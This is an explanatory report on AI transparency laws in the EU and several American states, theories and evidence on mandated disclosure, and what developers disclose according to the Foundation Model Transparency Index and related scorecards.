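# Technical transparency requirements for AI: what developers can feasibly disclose and what builds public trust

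## What transparency requirements ask of AI developers

A transparency requirement for artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule that obliges a company or public body to give specified information about an AI system, called a disclosure, to the public, a regulator or an auditor. Most of these rules apply to the developer, the organisation that trains a model or builds a system on it, which European law calls the "provider". Some apply to the deployer, an organisation such as a bank or public office that uses the system in its own work, for example to score loan applications or sort benefit claims.

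A modern AI model gets its behaviour from training, in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers until the model's outputs fit a large body of data. Unlike ordinary software, the model has no written instructions for its behaviour that a programmer could read. Outsiders who want to know what went into it, or where it fails, therefore depend heavily on what the developer discloses. For years developers decided for themselves how much to disclose, but between 2024 and 2026 the European Union and several American states replaced part of that discretion with legal requirements.

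### Four things called transparency

People who call for transparency in AI may mean any of four things, and a developer can fully provide one while withholding the others.

The most familiar transparency requirement is for developers to document their models. A training data summary describes the data used to train a model without disclosing the data itself. A system card, published with a model, covers its abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. A safety framework sets out the developer's rules for judging when a model is too dangerous to train or release, and what the developer will then do. Developers publish these documents online, but they give others only to companies that build on the model or, in confidence, to a regulator.

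An explanation accounts for only one output. Someone whose loan application was rejected wants to know why, and a system card showing that the model is usually right doesn't help. The loan officer also needs an explanation to decide whether to overrule the model.

Provenance marks travel with content and show that AI made it. A mark can be a visible label, a metadata record inside the file, or a watermark, which is a statistical signal hidden in the content. The marks are meant to benefit viewers, but most are invisible, so software usually reads them first. California requires the hidden record to convey the company's name, the system and its version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, according to the legislative analysis *California AI Transparency Act* (2026) by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

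Finally, some requirements give access to auditors, who examine a system or a developer's claims and are not part of the team responsible for them. Very little of what they see has to be made public. Under Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), an auditor may read the unredacted version of everything the developer has published, but the developer may forbid note-taking and require the auditor to read it on the developer's premises. In Europe, the European Commission's AI Office can order companies under its supervision to give it access to their AI systems and explain them, and can appoint outside auditors to help. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online edition of the EU's recent amendments, reproduces the full text of these powers.

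### The laws as they stand in December 2026

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. In July 2026 an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of those stages. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that the duties on high-risk systems, including those in Article 13, now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems in fields such as hiring, education and policing. For systems inside regulated products such as medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028, a year later than under the original Act.

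Most of Article 50, on telling people when they are dealing with AI, took effect on 2 August 2026 as planned. Companies whose content generators were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with the marking requirement, and that grace period has now ended. The Slovenian regulator AKOS stresses in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the deferral never covered the other duties, such as those on chatbots and deepfakes. The omnibus did not change the start date of Article 53, on general-purpose models.

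| Law | Who must comply | What they must disclose | To whom | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Developers of high-risk systems | Instructions for use, covering purpose, accuracy, known limits and how to interpret and oversee the outputs | Deployers | 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems; 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Developers of chatbots and content generators; deployers of deepfake and emotion-recognition tools | That a person is dealing with AI; machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text; labels on deepfakes | Users and viewers | 2 August 2026; marking by older generators, 2 December 2026 |
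| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Developers of general-purpose models, which train on broad data and serve many tasks | Training data summary; technical documentation | Summary to the public; documentation to companies building on the model and, on request, to regulators | 2 August 2025; models already on the market by then, 2 August 2027 |
| California AB 2013 | Developers of generative AI offered to Californians | Summary of the training datasets, including their sources and any copyrighted or personal material | The public | 1 January 2026 |
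| California SB 53 | Developers of the largest models; most duties only above $500 million in annual revenue | Safety framework; a report with each new model; serious incidents; risks from the developer's internal use | Framework and report to the public; the rest to the state's emergency office | 1 January 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act, as it took effect | Companies whose generative AI has over 1 million monthly users | Hidden marks in images, video and audio; an optional visible label; a free detection tool | Viewers and platforms | 2 August 2026 |
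| New York RAISE Act | As SB 53 | As SB 53, plus a statement of ownership and contacts | The public; an office in the Department of Financial Services | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As SB 53 | As the RAISE Act, plus a yearly independent audit | The public; the state's emergency agency and attorney general; the auditor | Ownership statement, 1 January 2027; framework and audit, 1 January 2028 |

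The last three state safety laws in this list, SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, are closely related. California's SB 53 came first, with duties starting in January 2026, according to Pillsbury's *New California AI Laws*. New York's governor signed the final text of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that it borrows some of California's key definitions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes these two laws and Illinois's SB 315 as together forming a de facto national standard.

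All three laws apply to "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Only a handful of models exceed that threshold today. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. It also notes that the laws cover developers anywhere in the world if people in the three states can use their models.

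In New York and Illinois, a frontier developer's revenue determines whether the "transparency report" it must publish with each new model has to cover risk. A developer with less than $500 million in annual revenue need only give its website, a way to get in touch, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their risk assessments and say how far outsiders took part in them.

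The start dates also leave gaps. A high-risk system already on the European market when Article 13 starts to apply is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, though the amended Act requires systems meant for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030. A hiring tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and never changes much could therefore stay exempt permanently. In Illinois, SB 315 sets no separate start date for the transparency report, which suggests that the duty begins when the law takes effect in January 2027. Yet a large developer's report must summarise assessments made under a framework that the law does not require until 2028.

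California's marking law is the least settled of the eight. The state and the EU had worked towards compatible rules. In the California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the chairs of the European working group on marking credit the Californian act with helping them to define their own rules. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* notes that the two still differ on text, which Article 50 covers and California's duties leave out. On 30 September 2026 the governor signed an amending bill, SB 1000. The bill's June draft dropped the million-user threshold and the duty to offer a visible label, so anyone who has to comply should work from the signed text rather than summaries of the original act.

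### The dispute over disclosure

Supporters of these laws argue that developers' current disclosures are uneven. In the opening findings of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the legislature acknowledges that the major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but says that not all developers give information that is "consistent and sufficient". With a fixed list of what developers must disclose, readers can see what a company has left out and compare it with others.

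The stronger part of their case is about malpractice. Once a developer has published rules for itself, an employee or a journalist can compare its conduct with them. New York and Illinois add legal force by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and by treating a large developer's breach of its own framework as a violation subject to civil penalties. Illinois also protects staff with safety duties who report a breach. On this view, the public can have a basis for trust even if most people never open a safety framework, as long as someone with the knowledge and motive to find fault does, and the public can see what happens when they find it.

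Critics doubt nearly every link in that chain. They say some of the information does not exist in a usable form. A developer that trained a model on much of the web may have no list of the works in it, and nobody can yet fully explain why a large model gave one answer and not another. Other information exists, but outsiders cannot check it, and a test score means little to a reader who cannot rerun the test. A detailed account of data and methods would also be useful to competitors. For this reason, the state laws let developers redact trade secrets, provided that they describe what kind of material they removed and why. Critics also complain that a long technical document, even a true one, gives most of the public nothing they can use.

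Lawmakers have supplied the critics with some evidence. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delays partly to late technical standards and national supervisors, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. However, this concerns the high-risk rules as a whole and shows little about how burdensome disclosure is. Senator Josh Becker, who wrote California's marking law, offers more direct evidence in his reasons for amending it, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes. He now says that some marking methods cannot yet withstand tampering or ordinary file conversion. Visible labels, even when accurate, may also lead people to assume that anything without a label is genuine.

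Illinois's audit is the most direct answer to the criticism that nobody can check what developers publish, but it is only a partial one. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and on the state of its internal controls. Neither finding establishes whether the model is safe or the framework is good.

Much of the disagreement over transparency requirements is about who will read the disclosures. Jakko Kemper and Daan Kolkman argue in *Transparent to whom* (2018) that nobody can hold an algorithm to account without a critical audience of people able and willing to question what they see. Supporters of the requirements tend to assume that such an audience exists or will form, while critics tend to picture an ordinary user who scrolls past the disclosures.

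### Trust and trustworthiness

Both camps speak of "building trust", a phrase that conflates trust with trustworthiness. Trust is a person's willingness to rely on something, and trustworthiness is whether that thing deserves it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill made this distinction central to the public debate in the 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, published as *A Question of Trust*, and in later work. O'Neill argues that more trust is a foolish aim by itself, because people also trust successful swindlers. The sensible aim is for people to trust only those who are honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand. Trust is also specific, so one might reasonably trust a developer to report its test scores honestly but not to decide when a model is too dangerous to sell.

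O'Neill is sceptical that transparency builds trust. Publication ends secrecy, but it does not necessarily prevent deception, which is what damages trust. People who know that outsiders will read their reports may write more guardedly or more flatteringly. Publishing large amounts of material does not help readers decide what to trust if they cannot test it. They need information they can assess, either by questioning the source or by relying on someone competent who has done so. Suppose a system card reports that a model gave harmful answers in 1% of tests. The figure alone does not show who chose the tests, whether the developer left out any bad runs, or whether the model on sale is the one it tested, and a reader would want to know these things before relying on it.

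A disclosure may also work by lowering trust. If a hospital learns from a diagnostic system's instructions that the system performs badly on children, and stops using it for them, the requirement has worked, even though a survey might show lower confidence in AI. The hospital now has calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the system's reliability.

Ananny and Crawford (2018), in *Seeing without knowing*, criticize an assumption behind most demands for openness, that people who can see a system will know how it works and can therefore govern it. They set out ten limitations of this ideal. Disclosure may not lead to understanding, because a mass of material can bury the part that matters, and a system that keeps changing may no longer match the version people inspected. Even when people understand a system, exposure achieves little if nobody has the power to act on it. The gap between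 seeing and knowing is unusually clear in AI models. Several developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training adjusts, but nobody can tell from those numbers how the model will behave with a new user.

Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the staff, data and institutions around the software as well as the software itself. Their argument counts against treating transparency as sufficient for accountability. It does not show that transparency is unnecessary, since an auditor with nothing to examine is in no better position than the public.

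Any requirement therefore has to pass two tests. The first is whether the developer can make the disclosure and someone else can check it. The second is whether the disclosure gives people good reason to trust, or to withhold trust, where before they could only guess. The short report that New York and Illinois require from smaller frontier developers easily passes the first test, since anyone can confirm a release date or a list of languages, but it does almost nothing to meet the second. A large developer's statement that its new model poses little catastrophic risk fails the first test because people can't tell whether it is true, though they would have every reason to care about it if they could.

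## Deciding who a disclosure is for

Whether a disclosure gives someone good reason to trust an AI system depends on who they are and what they have to decide. Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. An employer choosing between two such products wants to know how accurate each is on applicants like its own. A rejected applicant wants to know what counted against them. A labour inspector wants the rejection rates for men and women. A rule that only requires the company to be transparent about its system lets it disclose whatever is easiest, which may be something none of the three can use. So before listing what a disclosure must contain, a lawmaker needs to identify who will read it and which of their decisions it could change.

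### The disclosure cycle

The fullest account of how disclosure is supposed to work comes from Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, who compared eighteen disclosure policies, from nutrition labels to reports on toxic pollution. They began as sceptics and concluded that some of the policies were costly failures while others clearly worked. To explain the difference they traced what they call an action cycle. In *The Political Economy of Transparency* (2004), Fung, Weil and colleagues break it into six steps:

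1. A government adopts a disclosure rule.
2. An organisation releases information that it would otherwise have kept to itself.
3. Users notice the information and work out what it means for them.
4. They act differently, for example by buying another product.
5. The organisation notices the change and works out the reason.
6. It changes its product or its conduct.

A disclosure policy can change people's behaviour without doing any good. If shoppers read the new label on a packet of cookies and switch to a brand with less sugar but more saturated fat, the label has changed what they buy without reducing heart disease. Fung and colleagues would say that the policy had effects but was not "effective", a word they reserve for policies that significantly advance their purpose.

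The cycle can break down because the information is hard to obtain. American states that tried to publish hospitals' medical errors found that telling an error from bad luck took long investigation and expert judgement, and that often only the staff in the room could have reported an error.

More often, disclosure fails because users do not absorb the information or cannot act on it. People have little time and rely on habit, so they use new information only if it helps with something they already want, reaches them when and where they are making a decision, and makes sense to them. American employers must post data sheets on hazardous chemicals in the workplace. In one study, workers understood only about 60% of what the sheets contained, and a worker who understood all of it might still be unable to change jobs or persuade a manager to change the chemical. Many people who deal with AI have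 similarly little power to act on what they learn. An employee usually cannot choose which chatbot the firm buys, and a benefit claimant cannot take the claim to an office with a better algorithm.

Even when users react, the organisation may misread them or respond slowly. A cereal maker may blame falling sales on a rival's advertising when shoppers really want less sugar, and a car maker needs three or four years to redesign a model that buyers now consider unsafe. The organisation may also respond in the wrong way. Some manufacturers who had to report their toxic releases may have switched to unlisted chemicals that were perhaps worse. If a test score is required for AI models, a developer can similarly train a model to do well on that test and little else.

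More encouragingly, organisations often act before any user does. Fung and colleagues report that manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the first figures came out, presumably because they expected bad press. Disclosure can therefore work with few readers, provided that disclosers expect someone to read the information and use it against them.

### The case that nobody can use it

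*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) argues that requiring disclosure is a mistake. The two American law professors found several hundred disclosure mandates in the statutes of California, Michigan and Illinois, then surveyed the research on whether such mandates help people decide. They concluded that mandates regularly fail and that the failure is inherent in the method. For a mandate to succeed, lawmakers must pick the right information, companies must assemble and present it honestly, and readers must find it, understand it and weigh it correctly, usually for a choice they have never faced before. Few mandates meet all of these conditions. The paper cites an Illinois loan statute that explains how to calculate a refund of finance charges in a single sentence of about seventy words.

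Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, argues that mandated disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed" and may even leave people worse off. Disclosure does harm partly because it is easy to enact and hard to oppose, so a legislature may settle for it and never pass the rule that would have protected people. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2015), in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, want policymakers to ask which problems need regulation and then what kind would help.

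Their criticism is narrower than the slogan suggests. It applies to the standard set of facts that a company must give ordinary people to help them choose well. A label on a chatbot fits that description, and so does a system card if it is meant for the public, but an unredacted safety framework given to an auditor does not. They also don't claim that information never helps anyone. *Defending Disclosure*, in The Regulatory Review, objects that they overreach even about the kind of disclosure they criticize, and that they overlook many situations in which it seems to work.

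Supporters of the AI laws also argue that a few capable readers are enough. Journalists, researchers, campaigners and competitors can read the documents and pass on what matters. American environmental groups turned the pollution reports into rankings of factories that residents could search by postal code, and some large employers analyse hospital safety data and rank hospitals for their staff. Intermediaries can also put information where people make their choices. *Digitizing Disclosure* (Dai and Luca, 2020) tested what happened when San Francisco's restaurant hygiene scores were posted on the review site Yelp. According to an earlier conference summary of the paper, intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to the others, and an explicit warning on the worst restaurants cut those intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that had received a warning were also less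 likely to get a second.

This reply is the better guide to AI, where so much of the information is technical, but it holds only under certain conditions. Intermediaries cannot force a company to release what it withholds. They also have their own aims. Fung and colleagues note that an environmental group may exaggerate a danger to attract members, and a competitor has obvious reasons to interpret a disclosure uncharitably. Intermediaries also need the detail behind the summary. Ho argues in *Fudging the nudge* that full inspection records let outsiders test how well a food safety programme works, as well as informing diners.

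### The evidence from restaurant grades

The best-known test of these ideas took place in Los Angeles County. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens, and a month later the county voted to make restaurants display their latest hygiene grade, an A, B or C, in the window. Inspectors had visited for years, so the only change was that diners could see the result. In the chapter *What Makes Transparency Work?*, Fung, Graham and Weil present the scheme as a model because the grade is simple and diners see it at the door.

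*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that the grades raised inspection scores by about 5% and cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%. Restaurants' revenue, which had not responded to hygiene before, now did, and an A brought in 5% more than a B. The drop in admissions was the strongest evidence that hygiene had improved, since inspectors might simply have started marking more generously once a bad grade could hurt a business. Nearly thirty jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted grading, and officials or commentators cited the drop in admissions in 61% of the debates identified in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019).

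Ho and colleagues then challenged the finding. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California between 1995 and 1999. Ho and colleagues extended the hospital records to cover 1983 to 2009, and collected reports of salmonella infections back to 1964. The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had hit Southern California, peaking around 1994 and subsiding just as Los Angeles introduced the grades. Northern California, which made up much of the comparison group, had largely escaped the outbreak. In neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants, the salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, twice the fall in Los Angeles.

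They also ran a placebo test, treating the rest of Southern California as if it had introduced grades in 1998. The original statistical model showed a fall in admissions of roughly a quarter there, about the same as it showed for Los Angeles on their data. This was partly because the model assumed that food poisoning and other digestive illnesses followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, when one was falling and the other rising. With that corrected, admissions where posting was compulsory still showed a fall of about 18% compared with all of California. Compared with the rest of Southern California, which had been through the same outbreak, the effect was zero.

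In a reply under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their conclusion that admissions fell relative to the rest of the state. They accepted that the fall was not significant against the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the benefits of grading might have spilled over into neighbouring counties. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, answered that the region covers more than 55,000 square miles and that the decline began four years before the grades. They added that inspectors needed months to visit some 20,000 restaurants, whereas the supposed effect appeared everywhere within a single quarter. Unlike a spillover, the outbreak explains that timing, so Ho and colleagues have the stronger argument, and the 20% figure is not sound evidence of an effect of disclosure.

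They did not re-examine the hygiene scores or the restaurants' revenue. Diners still seem to have noticed the grades and spent accordingly, which is more than Ben-Shahar and Schneider's theory would predict. It is less certain that kitchens got cleaner. Jin and Leslie had relied on the hospital figures to rule out lenient grading, and the Transparency Policy Project, which Fung, Graham and Weil direct, itself reports some evidence that inspectors grew more lenient, along with grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. There is therefore solid evidence that users reacted in the disclosure cycle's model case, but rather weak evidence for the improvement in hygiene that the grades were meant to produce. The first concern with any plan to give AI models letter grades should be who assigns them.

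Expert readers did catch the error, but it took sixteen years, a team willing to track down decades of public health records, and an original study clear enough to replicate.

### Who reads AI documents now

*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 400 people about generative AI between October 2025 and April 2026: 250 end users, 94 builders (developers and members of product teams) and 56 policymakers or policy advisers. Respondents rated the importance of thirteen kinds of disclosure, such as cited sources, training data information and independent audits, and said whether the AI tool they had used last, or used regularly, provided each. The researchers also held a discussion with 20 of the end users.

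End users, builders and policymakers all ranked accurate output and protection of their personal data highest, and their average importance ratings were almost identical, at 82 to 84 out of 100. But end users said that only 47% of the thirteen items were available, while builders said 65% and policymakers 60%. Only 28% of end users felt that current practice met their needs very well, compared with about half of the other two groups.

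Existing documents mostly serve builders and, somewhat less, policymakers. Only 29% of end users had heard of system cards or used one, compared with 73% of builders and 68% of policymakers, and the end users who knew of them found them less useful than the other groups did. End users asked for each answer to come with its sources, an explanation in everyday words, and some sign of how confident the system was. Confidence signals were scarce for all three groups. The labels that Article 50 and California's marking law require ranked lower. Knowing that something is AI-generated was a priority for a third of policymakers but only about one in seven people in the other groups.

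The information people wanted depended on the decision they faced as well as on who they were. The share of end users who wanted to know the system's limits rose from 12% to 44% when the scenario changed from a trivial question to a health question. The share of builders who picked at least one item about data, testing or oversight rose from 56% to 77% when they had to choose between models instead of judging an answer.

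These figures are rough. The survey measured what people believed was available, so some end users may have missed information that was there, though a disclosure that users miss is nearly as bad as no disclosure. The averages also exclude respondents who could not say whether a given item existed, up to 121 for a single item. The researchers found most of the policymakers through their own contacts, and the policy scenario asked them to judge a chatbot's answer, which reveals little about what a regulator needs to enforce a law. Smith and colleagues also warn against reading the results as a case for less documentation. They want the same information to reach other people in other forms.

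The survey had no separate group for people assessed by an AI system or for authors whose work was used to train one, so their needs have to be inferred from the decisions they face. A rejected applicant may first need to find out, perhaps from a public register, that an AI system was involved. An author needs to know whether particular works were used in training, while a general reader might be content with the broad types of source.

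| Reader | Decision to make | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| User | Whether to rely on this answer | Sources, known limits, how confident the system is, what happens to personal data |
| Affected person | Whether to contest the outcome | The system's part in it, the main reasons, the personal data involved, where to appeal |
| Rights holder | Whether to object, seek payment or sue | Whether the developer used the work, where it got the copy, how to opt out |
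| Business customer | Which model to buy, and for which tasks | Test results on similar tasks, known failures, terms for handling data |
| Researcher | Whether to accept the developer's claims | Test methods, detailed results, enough access to repeat the tests |
| Regulator | Whether to investigate, order changes or seek a penalty | Unredacted risk assessments, incident reports, evidence that the developer followed its own rules |

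## Judging what developers can disclose and what it costs them

A lawmaker who knows what a rights holder or a regulator needs must still find out whether developers can supply it. Developers know best, but they have a motive to call an unwelcome disclosure impossible. The best independent check is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which a Stanford-led team of university researchers has published three times since October 2023. The Index records, item by item, what each major developer has disclosed about its main foundation model (another name for a general-purpose model). If a company says it cannot disclose something, anyone can look up whether a competitor already has.

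### How the Index works

The Index is a list of 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 34 indicators on what goes into a model (data, computing power, labour and money), 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use afterwards. Each indicator is worth one point, so publishing terms of use counts as much as naming the five largest sources of licensed data.

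For the first edition, the researchers searched the web for what ten companies had published. In 2024 they asked companies to submit their own reports, which could include information that was not yet public. In 2025 they approached 23 companies, and seven sent reports. The researchers wrote reports on six more that they considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI. Two researchers scored every answer separately, agreed on 89% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company could then see its scores and dispute them, clarify its answers or disclose more, which raised the average score by nearly ten points. The scorers judge whether an answer is specific enough, not whether it is true.

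The thirteen companies averaged just under 41 points. IBM scored 95, the highest mark in any edition, followed by two start-ups, Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66). Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35, DeepSeek 32, Meta 31, Alibaba 26 and Mistral 18. xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each.

Companies disclosed the least about training data. They earned 15% of the possible points for disclosing its size, languages, subject matter and availability to outsiders, and eight of the thirteen earned none. They earned 25% for disclosing how much people use the model and for what, 26% for the computing power behind it, and 29% for which products, businesses and governments rely on it. Yet every company published its terms of use, a change log and the uses it forbids. Companies benefit from publishing terms of use, which help them defend themselves in court, and change logs, which help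 customers build on their products.

How much a developer discloses seems to depend heavily on who its customers are. The four companies that aim their models at businesses averaged 68 points, the seven that serve businesses and consumers 30, and the two that serve mainly consumers 23. On data, computing power and other inputs, the business-focused group earned about five times as many points as the others, according to Stanford CRFM's own summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Wan and colleagues suggest that a business building on a model takes on some of its risks and therefore asks about them, whereas a consumer can do little with a list of data sources. IBM advertises its openness about training data. However, the business-focused group has only four companies, and one of them, Amazon, scored just 39.

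### Whether developers have become more secretive

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and just under 41 in 2025, but the scores are not fully comparable from one year to the next.

The researchers used the same indicators in 2023 and 2024, but in 2024 companies wrote their own reports, releasing new information on 16.6 indicators on average. Much of the improvement therefore came from companies disclosing information when asked.

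The questions also changed in 2025. Fifty-five indicators were new, only nine stayed exactly the same, and some of the old ones became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point with almost any description of its model's abilities, but in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. Four companies joined the Index with scores between 14 and 32, which pulled the average down further. The headline average fell by 17 points, while the published scores of the nine companies assessed in both years fell by about 6 points on average, and part of the comparison is still uneven because those nine faced harder questions in the second year.

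The share of companies that agreed to send a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. Companies that wrote their own reports scored about twice as high as those whose reports the researchers compiled, partly because only the companies could reveal unpublished facts. A low score may therefore mean that a company was unwilling to send a report.

Some of the decline was still real. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name one in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, which it had reported as 1.2 trillion tokens (the word fragments a model reads). Meta still disclosed the type of chip it used but no longer said how many.

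No 2026 edition of the Index appears to have come out yet. Narrower scorecards from this year also find large gaps. *Silent Updates* (2026) scored nine developers on how openly they report changes to models already in use. The average was 44%, and scores ranged from 8 out of 37 points for Meta to 23 for OpenAI. As part of a benchmark for the German public sector, *MÖVE* (2026) scored 39 models on 21 questions drawn from the AI Act's documentation rules, and they averaged 64%. A company's rank depends heavily on the questions asked, since OpenAI led the scorecard on updates after scoring below average in the Index.

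### What one company's disclosure proves

In 2024, 96 of the 100 indicators were each met by at least one developer, up from 82 the year before, and 89 were met by several. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024), in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, took this as confirmation that greater transparency is feasible. The result is good evidence against the claim that such information cannot exist, but weaker evidence of what a particular company could disclose at a tolerable cost.

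One reason is that some answers are easy to give. Some of the new information about data workers in 2024 came from companies stating that they used none. Since 2025, a company can also earn a point by explaining that it lacks the information and naming the supplier that holds it, or by pointing to a contract that forbids disclosure. A point earned this way shows only that the company answered the question, and the lawmaker still does not have the energy figure.

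IBM is an awkward example for a different reason, which is that competitors have little to gain from learning how to build a model as small as its Granite 3 8B. IBM met all 34 indicators on what went into the model and was the only developer to name its sources of licensed data, but it put the model's entire cost at $10 million. Wan and colleagues observe that the developers whose models are thought to have used the most computing power disclose the least about it. Google told them that its computing figures, combined with details of the model's design and data, could help competitors and attackers work out its methods. That argument may be wrong, but IBM's disclosures about a small model do not refute it.

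Public bodies have even less to lose from disclosure. Apertus 70B, which Swiss AI designed with the AI Act in mind, received the top score in *MÖVE*, 38 out of 42. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing a national model with its data and training code. Commercial developers rarely disclose this much. Mozilla checked sixteen notable releases described as open, and none included the account of the training data that the standard definition of open source requires.

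Company size, however, explains less than one might expect. Writer and AI21 Labs both outscored Google, Amazon and Meta by wide margins. Scores also vary widely among developers that release their models' weights. IBM and AI21 Labs average about 80 points, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta average about 30. Wan and colleagues conclude that company choice accounts for much of the variation. That seems right for start-ups and open developers, since similar companies behave so differently. It is less certain for the largest closed models, because no developer of one has yet disclosed its main inputs and shown the consequences.

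The inference from one company to another is therefore only as good as the resemblance between them.

| Who has disclosed it | Example from the Index | What a lawmaker can infer |
|---|---|---|
| The same company, earlier | OpenAI named its computing provider in 2024 but not in 2025 | It still can, unless a new contract prevents it |
| Close competitors | Anthropic and OpenAI published risk test results when they released their models; Google did not | Google very probably could |
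| Only a company in a different position | IBM named its sources of licensed data | The information can be compiled; what it would cost a larger rival is unknown |
| Nobody | How many test questions also appear in the training data | The developer holds both sets of data, so it should have to explain why it cannot compare them |

Companies' explanations help show whether they are unable to disclose information or reluctant to. Anthropic said the information for 27 indicators was proprietary, which implies that it exists. Google withheld some items for fear that outsiders would tamper with its training data, and others to protect trade secrets or confidential costs. Only two of its reasons amounted to inability. It said that the industry has no standard method for reporting environmental effects, and that some distribution channels and later effects are hard to measure. Lawmakers can remove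 the first obstacle by prescribing a method. Trade secrets need a different remedy, such as giving the information to a regulator instead of the public.

Some companies also disclose more when asked. Sixteen companies had promised the Biden administration that they would protect their models' weights from theft, but by the end of 2024 eleven of them had published nothing about how. Eight of the thirteen companies in the 2025 Index described their protections, some for the first time. The eight included Anthropic and Google, which had cited security as a reason for not answering other questions.

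### What compliance costs

Good figures on the cost of disclosure are scarce, even from governments that have looked for them. The UK government's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) assesses four options for reforming copyright, two of which include transparency duties, but puts no monetary value on any option because the evidence is still changing too quickly. According to the report, high-level public summaries of training data are likely to be feasible with existing practices, detailed reports that an auditor could check would be more complex, and a list of every copyrighted work used in training may not be feasible.

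The same assessment warns that costs could be prohibitive for small firms, but this mainly refers to having to license every copyrighted work, which would mean negotiating with many owners and paying their fees. A firm that only has to describe its data avoids both. The government also considers whether strict rules would drive developers away. It cites Meta's 2024 decision to withhold a Llama model from Europe, which Meta blamed on unpredictable regulation, but adds that developers have not withdrawn models in response to the EU's transparency requirements.

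Other official work contains little specifically about disclosure. Ireland's Department of Enterprise concluded that the AI Act would leave most small firms unaffected because it would place obligations only on high-risk applications. That reasoning leaves out Article 50, which also applies to a five-person company with a chatbot. The EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform describes a study of small firms' costs under the Commission's 2021 draft of the Act. The researchers modelled the whole process of making a high-risk system compliant and having it assessed, so their estimates don't separate out the cost of the documents.

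A British-funded project asked small firms how they understood the rules. Krook, Winter and colleagues (2024), in *Transparency Regulation Toolkit for Responsible AI*, drew on workshops in Bristol and Antwerp with people from industry, government and universities. They did not estimate the cost of compliance, but they give some idea of the work involved. A data scientist at a small firm described data scattered across many sources, some of it unstructured, and hoped that organizing it would also satisfy the transparency rules. For a firm like that, most of the expense is in record-keeping that it arguably needs anyway. Another participant complained that the AI Act requires staff training without specifying its length or content, and small firms have to pay someone to interpret such gaps.

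The toolkit also shows how quickly the cost of disclosure rises with its quality. Suppose a company publishes an AI-written newsletter that sometimes contains errors. It can add a sentence telling readers to check the facts, which costs almost nothing. Labeling each item as AI-generated, reviewed by an editor or fully verified is far more useful, but the company must then pay people to review and verify.

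The Index provides a rough measure of the effort involved. Companies had four weeks to respond to its 100 questions, with up to two more if they asked, and in that time they had to collect facts from different teams and clear them for release. Seven companies produced a report in that time in 2025, while one of those that declined said its team was too busy. For a company with orderly records, compiling such a report seems to take weeks of staff time rather than months. A legal requirement may take more work, since companies volunteering for the Index could leave the hardest questions unanswered and risked no fine for a mistake.

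### How thresholds shift the burden

A training data summary takes about the same work whether the developer earns $4 million a year or $4 billion, so a uniform requirement burdens small developers the most. Most legislatures address this by exempting companies below a certain threshold.

The frontier threshold in the American safety laws depends on the computing power used in training, which a developer knows and cannot easily change afterwards. But computing power is only a proxy for danger. A developer that achieves the same abilities with less of it stays exempt, while more and more ordinary models will cross the threshold as computing gets cheaper.

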